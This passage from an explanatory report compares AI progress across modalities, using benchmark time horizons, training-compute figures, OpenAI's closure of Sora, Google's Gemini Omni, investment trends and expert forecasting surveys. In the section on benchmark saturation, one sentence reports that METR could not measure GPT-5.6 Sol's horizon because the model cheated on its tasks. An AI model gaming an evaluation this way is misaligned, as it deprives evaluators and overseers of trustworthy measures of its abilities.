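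The same calculation puts Astra's horizon at about 1.45 times Sol's. OpenAI released Sol in July 2026 and Astra no later than October, so by this estimate the horizon for computer use was doubling at least once every seven months. The estimate is too rough to confirm METR's figure, but it shows no sign that progress has stalled.

Extrapolation also gives little support to the idea that a lagging field will overtake language. If software and computer use both double every four months, the lag stays at 23 months and the 50-fold gap never closes. Suppose instead that computer use doubled every three months while software continued at four. It would draw level after

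log₂(50) / (1/3 − 1/4) ≈ 68 months

or more than five and a half years. The fastest trend METR measured did double about every three months, but it was for mathematics contests, which models take in text.

### Why some fields improve faster

The main explanation is that a model can practice a task more through reinforcement learning when a computer can easily check the results. Epoch AI points out that the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are easy to check automatically and which developers have deliberately targeted. The judgment tasks in METR's November update are very hard to check. It may take months to learn whether a new research direction is good, so a model can't practice choosing directions thousands of times.

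WeirdML may be an exception. It involves programming, and software scores the results, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration there. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. The analysis also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. If the result is real, automatic checking allows fast progress only when developers train on that kind of task.

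Self-driving software takes longer to check as it improves, because its most important failures happen on real roads and become rarer. If a car fails once in 100 hours, engineers need 1,000 hours of driving to see about ten failures. Once it fails only every 1,000 hours, they need 10,000. Developers of a programming model can avoid this problem by writing harder exercises.

Trouble with perception can also lower scores. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, when they got the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures. With the descriptions, they did better than most people. Much as with Zeller and colleagues' parking puzzles, the models could reason about the problem but had trouble seeing it. A field that depends on vision can therefore start far behind and still improve quickly. On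 part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people averaged 88.9%. But the best models of 2025 were still barely better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible.

Progress also depends on what companies prioritize. Khoja and Hiscott think audio lagged mostly because the largest AI companies gave it little attention, and note that Sesame AI, a small startup, had built better voice models than they had. Differences in priorities make it hard to tell how much a field progresses because its results are easy to check. Programming has results that are easy to check, but it also has plenty of training data and customers who pay well, and any of the three could have drawn developers to it.

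If ease of checking is the main factor, fast and slow progress won't divide neatly between language and other modalities. Models should improve quickly at robot tasks in a good simulator and at operating a computer through its screen, where software can often confirm that a file was saved or a form was sent. Making an emotionally moving film or giving wise written advice will be harder to practice.

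### What a combined score measures

An overall score can rise because a model got better at what it already did or because it learned to do something new. *A Definition of AGI* measures progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI with the mental range of a well-educated adult) by scoring models on ten abilities worth 10 points each, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and auditory processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja, who worked on the paper, and Hiscott say GPT-5's main improvements include support for images and audio, mathematics, and a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once).

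Vision and hearing are worth 20 points together, and GPT-5 still fell short in both, so they must account for less than two-thirds of the 30-point gain. Their exact share depends on how much weight each ability gets. If, as a made-up example, they contributed 10 points and the other eight abilities contributed 20, they would account for a third of the gain. But if vision and hearing made up half of the total score instead of a fifth, the same two models would differ by 37.5 points, with 25 from vision and hearing and 12.5 from everything else. Vision and hearing would then account for two-thirds of the gain.

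Both weightings are reasonable. Giving ten human abilities equal weight helps judge how closely a system resembles a person, but it doesn't measure how much each ability matters to users or to the rest of the system. The gain also fits the absorption view, since OpenAI added images and audio to its language models. Long-term learning from experience is also worth 10 points, and both models scored zero on it.

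How an index weights its benchmarks can change which model ranks first. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the part that covers software engineering, so an index made up mostly of programming benchmarks would have reversed their order.

### Saturation, selection and missing human times

Testers can locate a model's limit only if their test includes tasks the model fails. Understanding AI explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to show where its limit lay. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR marked all horizons above that length as unreliable. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical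 mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

Longer tasks help but don't solve every problem. METR could not give a reliable horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated, according to Metavert. Whether a benchmark is saturated may also depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzles, with one harness and 62.7% with another, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

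The choice of tasks can change the trend as well as individual scores. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its test set, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because the older model's estimate fell and the newer one's rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR considers the new set an improvement, but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

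The choice of benchmarks could also make progress look faster across all the fields METR compared. Researchers prefer tests that are easy to run and score, which are also the easiest to train on. They may also build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon, since a test on which every model scores zero for years attracts little interest. METR acknowledges both problems. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, involve skills that hardly appear in its comparison. The sample includes too few slow-moving fields to show whether a field that starts far behind will usually catch up.

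Scores from different years may not be comparable even when the benchmark's name stays the same. Epoch AI found that open models' results on one science test depended on which company hosted the model. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, and new models had more of these problems than established ones. A new model's first scores can therefore be too low, and its later scores can rise without any change to the model.

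Human completion times for benchmark tasks are often guesses. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that were supposed to take eight hours or more. For the mathematics contests in METR's comparison of fields, researcher Thomas Kwa, who had taken the exam several times, estimated how long each question should take and assumed that the longest took five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, METR divided the length of recorded demonstrations by the human success rate of 0.7236, which raised every time estimate by 38%.

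An error that affects all tasks equally would leave the growth rate unchanged, because doubling every estimated time also doubles every model's horizon. An error that grows with task length is more serious. If people really need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, the latest horizons are too long and recent progress looks faster than it was.

The people METR times also start each task without knowing the project, as a new contractor would. An employee who already knows it would finish sooner, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily replace eight hours of that employee's work.

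### How far the trends can be extended

If the horizon is now 40 hours, or one working week, and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or about one working year, in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take until early 2030. People who extrapolate these trends have sometimes predicted too little progress. For example, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered that much too low.

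The data aren't enough to determine which curve to extend. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each data set and checked how well they predicted the next six months. Several accelerating curves did about as well as the best one. These curves nearly match over the recent past but would differ widely a few years from now.

An S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, is particularly hard to rule out. METR sees no slowdown in its data and doesn't try to fit an S-curve, because the early part of one looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. If the ceiling were ten times today's horizon, or about ten working weeks, growth would have slowed by only 10% so far. The doubling time would have risen from 3.6 months to 4, a change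 far too small to detect in measurements this noisy.

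## Compute, spending and use in deployed products

Companies have to commit chips and money before anyone knows which of those curves is right. Their decisions show where they expect a return, and their sales show what customers will pay for. Neither directly measures how fast a technology is improving, because companies sometimes drop a product that works well.

### Training compute by field

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of notable models going back to 2010. The largest language models and the largest vision models used similar amounts until 2020, when language pulled away. The table gives the largest model up to each date, in FLOP:

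| By the end of | Text | Vision | Text and vision together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | none listed |
| 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² | none listed |
| 2021 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| September 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The vision column leaves out LLaVA-OV-72B, which Epoch AI lists under vision. It adds vision to a finished language model, Qwen2-72B, and both models have the same compute figure, 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The visual training was evidently too small to change the rounded total.

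Between late 2019 and 2024, the compute used to train the largest vision model grew about 2.3-fold a year, while the compute used to train the largest text model grew about 4.4-fold a year. Meta's language model Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, took 24 times as much compute to train as its video model Movie Gen Video, published that October.

Epoch AI credits the rapid growth of language models to the success of transformers, the type of network that nearly all of them use. That can only be part of the explanation, because vision researchers adopted transformers too, yet Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer from 2023, used less compute than GPT-3 had in 2020. Demand probably mattered as well. A company could sell one large language model for writing, programming and answering questions, while a model that only recognized images had fewer uses.

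Text-only models have since fallen behind as well. Grok 4, an xAI model that also handles images and speech, used about 13 times as much compute as the largest text-only model and about 300 times as much as the largest vision-only one. This fits the absorption view. However, Epoch AI's figures don't separate out the compute used for images, so we can't tell from them how much images contributed to Grok 4's abilities.

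Robot controllers show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. OpenVLA, which a group of universities and companies released in 2024, took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total to train. About three-quarters of that went into training Llama 2-7B, the language model at its core.

Epoch AI's list ends in September 2025 and has no entry for Sora or Google's Veo. If those models took much more compute to train than Movie Gen Video, video was closer to language in training compute than the table shows. The figures also cover only training, and a popular video service can use a lot of compute to generate clips.

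### Earlier shifts of attention

Other fields looked like the center of AI before language did. AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers into computer vision. Much of the attention shifted to games after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2019, systems from OpenAI and DeepMind beat professional players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. OpenAI released GPT-3 a year later, and over the next few years both labs moved most of their effort to language models.

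Attention moved from vision to games and then to language, but not because the older field had stopped improving. Vision models kept getting larger and better after both shifts, and developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, the method behind the game-playing systems. Video or robotics could therefore become the new center of attention while language models continue to improve. Language models could also become one part of whatever comes next.

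A lack of compute can also delay progress on a promising idea. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that played games, controlled a robot arm and held conversations. According to Epoch AI's figures, it took about one six-hundredth of the compute used for PaLM, Google's language model from a month earlier. Gato's modest abilities are weak evidence of what the same approach could have done with PaLM's compute budget.

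Two shifts in the 14 years since AlexNet are too few to predict a third. They average one every seven years, but if shifts occurred at random, a standard 95% interval for the true average would run from one every two years to one every 58. Real shifts aren't random, and the record is even less informative as a result, because laboratories watch each other and tend to move together, and both shifts involved many of the same companies and people.

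### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024 but took another ten months to release it. By then Runway, Kling and other companies had impressive rivals on the market, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI later compared the first Sora to GPT-1 and thought that Sora 2, released in September 2025, might be the video equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The new Sora app was a social network where people could put lifelike versions of themselves and their friends into videos.

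Downloads of OpenAI's Sora app peaked within two months of its launch. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives estimates from the research firm Appfigures of 2.5 million downloads in October, 3.2 million in November, 2.2 million in December and 1.2 million in January. Downloads fell 63% from the November peak to January, and the widely quoted 45% drop covers only the change from December to January.

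Most people who tried the Sora app did not keep using it. These estimates add up to 9.6 million downloads from September to January, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that users peaked at about a million, then fell to around 500,000 and never recovered.

OpenAI's Sora app brought in little money directly. Users spent $540,000 in the app in December and $367,000 in January, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. The January figure is about $12,000 a day, while Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. In-app spending understates Sora's income because most of its revenue came from people who paid for OpenAI's subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

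A loss of $1 million a day comes to about $1 per daily user at the peak, or about $2 if the loss stayed the same after half of them had left. The cheaper of the two subscriptions that included Sora cost $20 a month, or 67 cents a day, and that fee also had to cover the subscriber's use of ChatGPT.

Yet closing Sora would have done little to reduce OpenAI's losses. Sora lost about $90 million a quarter, while Shao cites a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion for the whole company in one recent quarter.

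The stronger reason was the shortage of chips. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a company $2 and earns $3 from video or $6 from coding. Video makes a profit of $1 an hour, but if coding customers are waiting for capacity, using the chip for video means giving up a $4 profit. Sora was losing money, so the case for moving its chips was even stronger. If chips became plentiful, a company could run every service that covered its own costs.

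OpenAI's actions fit this explanation. Before it announced the closure on March 24, 2026, it reportedly moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, that ran coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another model to make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided this would cost too much and gave up video generation altogether. CNN (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Anthropic's success with Claude Code added to the pressure on OpenAI.

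Copyright was also a problem, but probably not the decisive one. AP reports that OpenAI restricted videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and other public figures only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. According to The Decoder, some people inside OpenAI also worried that large numbers of low-quality videos would harm the company's reputation.

The agreement with Disney showed that a company could solve part of the copyright problem by paying for a license. Disney planned to invest up to $1 billion in OpenAI, show selected Sora videos on its streaming service, and use Sora for marketing and special effects. Disney would also let OpenAI train on its footage. Disney made the agreement in December 2025, after the first wave of complaints, so it still saw a use for the technology. Axios reports that OpenAI's exit ended the deal before any money changed hands.

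OpenAI said in March that the Sora researchers would continue to work on world simulation for robots. Within eight months it had disbanded its robotics team too, having found that its general-purpose models could control robots directly. The decision seems to have come quickly, since OpenAI had booked a booth at a leading robotics conference that week and Shao found it empty.

Sora may still return as a professional tool. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) summarizes a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. The startup's founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora, and the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. The startup would customize Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive shares. They had not decided whether the startup would get the model's weights.

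Sora fell behind because competitors had released better models, so its closure is poor evidence that video models had stopped improving. The closure does suggest that OpenAI did not consider video generation essential for its next language model. If training a model to generate video had greatly improved reasoning, OpenAI would have had a reason to continue even without the app. But a language model can also learn from video input without generating video, and closing Sora did not rule that out.

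### Google's combined model

In May 2026, by contrast, Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented Omni as a way to combine Gemini's reasoning with the ability to create images, sound and video. A user can submit a photograph, a sound recording and a written description in one request, get a video, and then ask for changes in ordinary language. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), each edit builds on the last, so the characters and setting should stay the same.

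The merger is incomplete. Google plans for Omni to produce images and audio eventually, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists only text and video as outputs. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page still listed separate models for images, music, interactive worlds and robots, along with Veo for cinematic video. These models may be less separate than they appear, since Genie 4 builds on Omni.

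It isn't clear how closely Omni combines language with video. Google had not disclosed how Omni's design relates to Veo 3, according to The Next Web. A single network might learn from text and video together, or a language model might write detailed instructions for a separate video generator. Users could get similar videos either way, but only the first design would allow video training to improve the language model's own reasoning.

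Omni can learn visual tasks from examples in a prompt, but the experiments that showed this did not determine whether the ability came from language or video. Google's decision to combine the models shows that it expects language ability to improve video, but it is weaker evidence that video will improve language.

Google also had commercial reasons to continue that OpenAI lacked. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) notes that Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou all own large video platforms, which give their video models training data and show which clips people watch. OpenAI had to make deals with outside companies such as Shutterstock and Disney. Sacra does research for investors, and its account favors business advantages as an explanation, but there is a real difference in the data these companies have.

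YouTube also gave Google an existing audience. Google offered Omni for free in YouTube Shorts, while OpenAI had to persuade people to join a new social network. Better video tools could help YouTube even if nobody paid for them separately, so the same video generator can be worth more to Google than to OpenAI.

Google set some limits before launch that could prevent complaints like those about Sora. To make a digital double of themselves, users have to record their face and voice while reading out a series of numbers. Google also held back general speech editing, which could make people appear to say things they never said, and added an invisible watermark to every video. These precautions address impersonation, but they don't settle whether a developer may train on copyrighted films.

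*Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30% cut to Omni's price in November, and the new version can make 15-second clips instead of 10-second ones. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (ADSLZone, 2026) gives the new price as $0.07 a second at 720p, or $4.20 a minute. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave $9.64 a minute for version 1.1. The 30% cut explains only part of that difference, so their figure probably reflects other settings or charges.

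Even the new price is high for casual use. The Sora app let users make about five free 10-second videos a day. At Omni's price, those 50 seconds would cost $3.50 a day, or about $105 a month. To fit the same amount into a $20 subscription, with nothing left over for other features, the price would have to fall to about 1.3 cents a second, which would take five more cuts of 30%. Google's own costs may be well below its price, but the calculation helps explain why video is harder to give away than text.

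### What customers pay for

Much of the demand for video comes from professionals. Kling made more than $100 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Sora's in-app purchases totaled about $2.1 million, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months*, but that figure leaves out Sora's share of subscription revenue, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, Kling's sales show that people will pay for generated video they find useful.

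At Omni's November price, a 15-second clip costs $1.05, so a filmmaker who needs ten attempts to get a good one pays $10.50. That is very little compared with hiring actors and a crew, but a lot for a joke to send to a friend. Video models may therefore become important in film and advertising well before they are cheap enough for everyday use.

*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* concludes that OpenAI's video products attracted fewer paying subscribers than its business and coding applications. VentureBeat reports that Claude spread rapidly among businesses in early 2026 because it was good at programming and at finishing computer tasks on its own. Employers can compare the cost of a coding agent with the programmer time it saves, so the agent is easy to sell when the saving is clear.

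These sales are evidence for the view that progress will come from products as well as the view that it will come from language models. OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its browser in one desktop application. Some customers may choose such a product because it is convenient, even if its model is no better than a competitor's, so revenue alone doesn't show how much of the value comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

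Counts of what people ask a chatbot to do can also mislead, because a small share of requests can account for a large share of a company's costs. If 5% of requests were for video and the rest were for text, and a video took 100 times as much compute as a written reply, video would account for 84% of the compute. These numbers are invented, but generating a Sora clip did take minutes and much more processing than text. Counts also don't measure how much users value each response. A user may value one good video more than a hundred short answers, or less than a single correct diagnosis.

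Sales are a better guide to what people want from AI now than to new abilities, because nobody can buy a product that doesn't work yet. A household robot that can wash dishes might have millions of buyers, but today's sales figures would not show that demand.

### Investment in world models

Investors have committed far more money to chatbots than to world models. ABC News describes commitments of trillions of dollars to leading developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. LeCun's world-model company has raised about a billion dollars.

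This doesn't mean investors consider chatbots a thousand times as promising. Much of the money for chatbots goes into data centers, which can also train video and robot models, and a small research company can't usefully spend as much as a company that serves hundreds of millions of people. Hebert, who has worked in robotics for more than four decades, says some of the advances behind chatbots can also help build a robot's "brain".

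Early investors don't need to think a company will probably succeed. A company with a 2% chance of becoming worth $100 billion has an expected value of $2 billion, even if it is worthless in every other case. A billion-dollar investment can therefore make sense to someone who thinks world models will most likely fail, so it is better evidence that a breakthrough is possible than that one is near.

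Investors have continued to put money into AI video since OpenAI left. The video startup Utopai reached a valuation of at least $1 billion in October, The Information reports. Katzenberg and Peebles's startup was also in talks with investors about a large funding round and planned to train its own video model if it raised enough, according to reports summarized by 智东西. Peebles knew Sora's costs better than almost anyone, so his decision to stay in the field suggests that he blamed the business more than the technology, though he also stands to gain if investors agree.

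### Extended reality

Extended reality has attracted large investments without becoming a common way to use AI. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 because it expected people to spend much of their time in virtual worlds, and the division that makes its headsets and glasses has lost billions of dollars a year. Apple began selling its Vision Pro headset in 2024 for $3,499, far more than most people would pay for an extra screen. Meta has since focused more on smart glasses, which are lighter than headsets and easier to wear in public.

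Weak headset sales are not evidence of weak AI, because people may reject a headset with excellent software for being heavy, expensive or isolating. Strong sales of smart glasses would not show that extended reality had replaced language models either, because the glasses can rely on those models. When someone asks their glasses to translate a menu, the glasses supply the camera and speaker, and a multimodal model reads the menu and produces the translation.

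Sales of headsets and glasses are also a poor predictor of how much first-person video the devices will supply for training robots. A few people who record skilled work for hours may be more useful than millions who mostly use their glasses to listen to music.

### Cheaper models and the idea of a settled layer

Electricity is an example of what a settled layer would look like. Suppliers sell practically the same power, so they compete on price, and most innovation happens in the appliances. Castricato described language models in similar terms when he told ABC News that the field had passed the point of real fundamental research. Falling prices and similar models seem to support him, but prices can also fall, and models can remain similar, while the models are improving quickly.

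Prices can fall because the technology is improving. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took less than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's figures, but is much more capable. This was possible because researchers had improved how they designed and trained models.

A drop in the price of a task that models could already do doesn't show whether the best model has improved. If a task cost $1 last year and costs 10 cents now, the leading model may have stayed the same or become able to do much harder tasks. Developers can also use the savings to have a model reason for longer, in which case the price per token falls while the price of a difficult answer stays the same or rises.

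Leading models can also be similar to each other while progress is fast. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 score nearly the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both score well above GPT-5. A customer who compares only the two leading models might miss how much better both are than last year's best.

The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose the best open model is always six months behind the best closed one, and both gain 14 points a year on the index. The gap then stays at seven points. If the closed models stopped improving, the open one would catch up within six months. A short lag that lasts for years is therefore a sign that closed models are still improving. A shrinking lag is harder to interpret, because open models may have sped up or closed models may have slowed down.

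Lower prices and close competition among models help the companies that build products on them. When several models are good enough for a task, these companies can choose the cheapest and switch when a better one appears. They can also afford features that call the model many times, such as having one copy check another's output. Profit may therefore shift from model developers to product companies, even if most of the improvement still comes from the models.

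The largest training run on Epoch AI's list grew 24-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025. The leading companies would have little reason to spend more on new language models if they thought these models had settled. Companies can overspend, and a bigger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. But when chips were scarce in March 2026, OpenAI gave up its best-known video product to free chips for another language model.

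## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and their record

Forecasters who give a probability and a date make predictions that other people can check later. Companies and investors show what they expect by where they put their money, but they rarely say what would prove them wrong.

### How researchers collect and combine forecasts

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, about four times as many as the year before. It asked them about AI in general and about 39 specific tasks. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which makes it less likely, though not impossible, that enthusiasts were overrepresented.

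The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and sends the same participants new questions every month. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in geopolitical forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. These categories don't show how many of the experts work on robots or video.

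Forecasting sites such as Metaculus let people answer a question and change their answer when news arrives. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%.

Combining dates takes more work. In the AI Impacts surveys, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers fit a continuous curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's answers and then combine the curves. One way is to average them:

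*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

The headline date is the year in which *F* reaches 50%. An alternative is the median of the experts' own 50% dates. The choice matters when a few experts give much later dates than the rest. If three experts give 2030, 2040 and 2100, their median is 2040 but their mean is 2057.

A single combined date also hides how much people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a handful of famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance, but the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter 30% or less.

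### How forecasts are scored

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score rewards honesty because someone who believes the chance is *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

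Some forecasting questions are much easier than others, so ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, adjusts its Brier scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024 and that AI systems now answer entirely different questions, so any comparison between humans and AI systems depends on the adjustment. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in their staying ahead.

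Other evidence also suggests that AI systems have nearly caught up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, which could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

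AI systems could therefore answer many more questions about AI progress than a panel of busy experts can. However, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. These are about how one event would change the chance of another, for example how much sooner robots could clean a kitchen if developers had a million hours of first-person video. Predicting what would shift progress from one modality to another requires answering questions of this kind.

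Collective forecasts generally have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A good record on elections and prices also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts of a fast-changing technology.

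### Turning the question into one that can be resolved

Nobody can score an answer to "Which modality will lead?" because the question doesn't specify a quantity to measure, a data source for it or a deadline. A forecasting question needs all three so that people who disagree now will agree later about who was right.

In spring 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any language model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Metaculus forecasters estimated the probability that a general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would be commercially available before 2030, with a price limit of $20,000. In the version with 112 forecasters, the combined probability was 74%.

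The first question needs a rule about which version of METR's task set counts, because METR changed the set in November. On the second, people could disagree about whether a robot that learns to fold towels but not shirts is general-purpose. A "yes" also wouldn't show which camp was right, because the robot's controller might be built on a language model.

"Drive progress" has several meanings, and each needs its own question. These invented examples show how someone might write them:

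| Meaning | A question that can be resolved |
|---|---|
| A modality improves quickly | Will any video model average at least 90 out of 100 on a named physics benchmark by the end of 2027? |
| It improves general ability | Will a published experiment show that adding video to training, with the text unchanged, raises the average on 15 named text benchmarks by at least five points by the end of 2028? |
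| It attracts more compute | Will Epoch AI list a video-only model that took more compute to train than any language model by the end of 2028? |
| It becomes more useful | Will Kling report more than $2 billion in revenue for 2028? |

The answers could easily be yes, no, no and yes, so a forecaster could be right that video will succeed commercially but wrong that it will make AI more intelligent.

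Some things worth forecasting have no suitable benchmark. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a survey that measured progress by how a hypothetical panel of experts would compare the economic value of models, using benchmarks and other investigations. This avoids tying the forecast to one test but makes it depend on how the experts would judge.

### What the surveys found

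In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society for AI researchers, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield general intelligence. This is weak evidence that language models will level off, though people often cite it for that, because a language model could keep improving for many years and still fall short of general intelligence. The result also doesn't show what is missing, which might be video, a body, a better way to learn from experience, or something nobody has tried. And because "current approaches" keep changing, it would be hard to judge in 2035 whether the 76% had been right.

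The AI Impacts survey asked researchers when AI would reach specific milestones. Their combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing site from scratch, fine-tune a language model by itself, and write a song that could pass for a new one by a popular musician. Researchers therefore expected the music milestone about as soon as the two software milestones.

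The survey's 50% date for machines that outperform people at every possible task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Its 50% date for the full automation of every occupation was 2116. Those outcomes are closely related, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording. The 13-year shift in a single year also suggests that many researchers don't hold firm views about such distant dates.

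LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a narrower scope. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. A model that cannot control a robot could qualify.

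The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it happened, their median date was 2050. The two answers together imply a probability of about

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

that the panel will agree by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, so the overall probability would pass 50% in the late 2050s. This is approximate, since the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

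LEAP's date is later than the AI Impacts date of 2047, which is odd because the AI Impacts milestone includes physical work and should be harder to reach. The samples differ, and LEAP requires a majority of the panel to agree, but the wording probably matters too. Neither date is much help in comparing robots with language models.

The institute has also run a wave of questions on robotics and asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Answers to the AGI question are more relevant to the choice between modalities than a predicted date is, because two experts could both predict AGI in 2050 while one expects it from larger language models and the other from agents that learn by acting in the world. The institute can make such reasons testable by first collecting open answers. In an earlier wave, it asked panelists to list AI's cognitive limitations, then turned the most common ones into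 a forecasting question for the next wave.

Panelists' forecasts for self-driving cars suggest what they expect from AI in the physical world. In the last quarter of 2024, autonomous vehicles made 0.27% of rideshare trips in the United States. For the end of 2030, the median expert predicted 20%, the public 12% and superforecasters 8%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panelist compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects nearly all trips to be autonomous eventually, but thinks companies will have to deal with new regulations in city after city.

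Panelists' professions explained little of their disagreement. When the institute compared its expert groups question by question, only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. People in the AI industry were not clearly more optimistic than economists. A financial interest in AI may therefore influence anonymous forecasts less than it influences company founders' public statements.

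### Asking panelists to predict each other's answers

One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, beats any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the figure for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this figure as the chance experts gave that scenario of happening.

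The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why this matters. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they think the panel is 90% likely to recognize it. If it doesn't, they think the panel is still 20% likely to pick "rapid". The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

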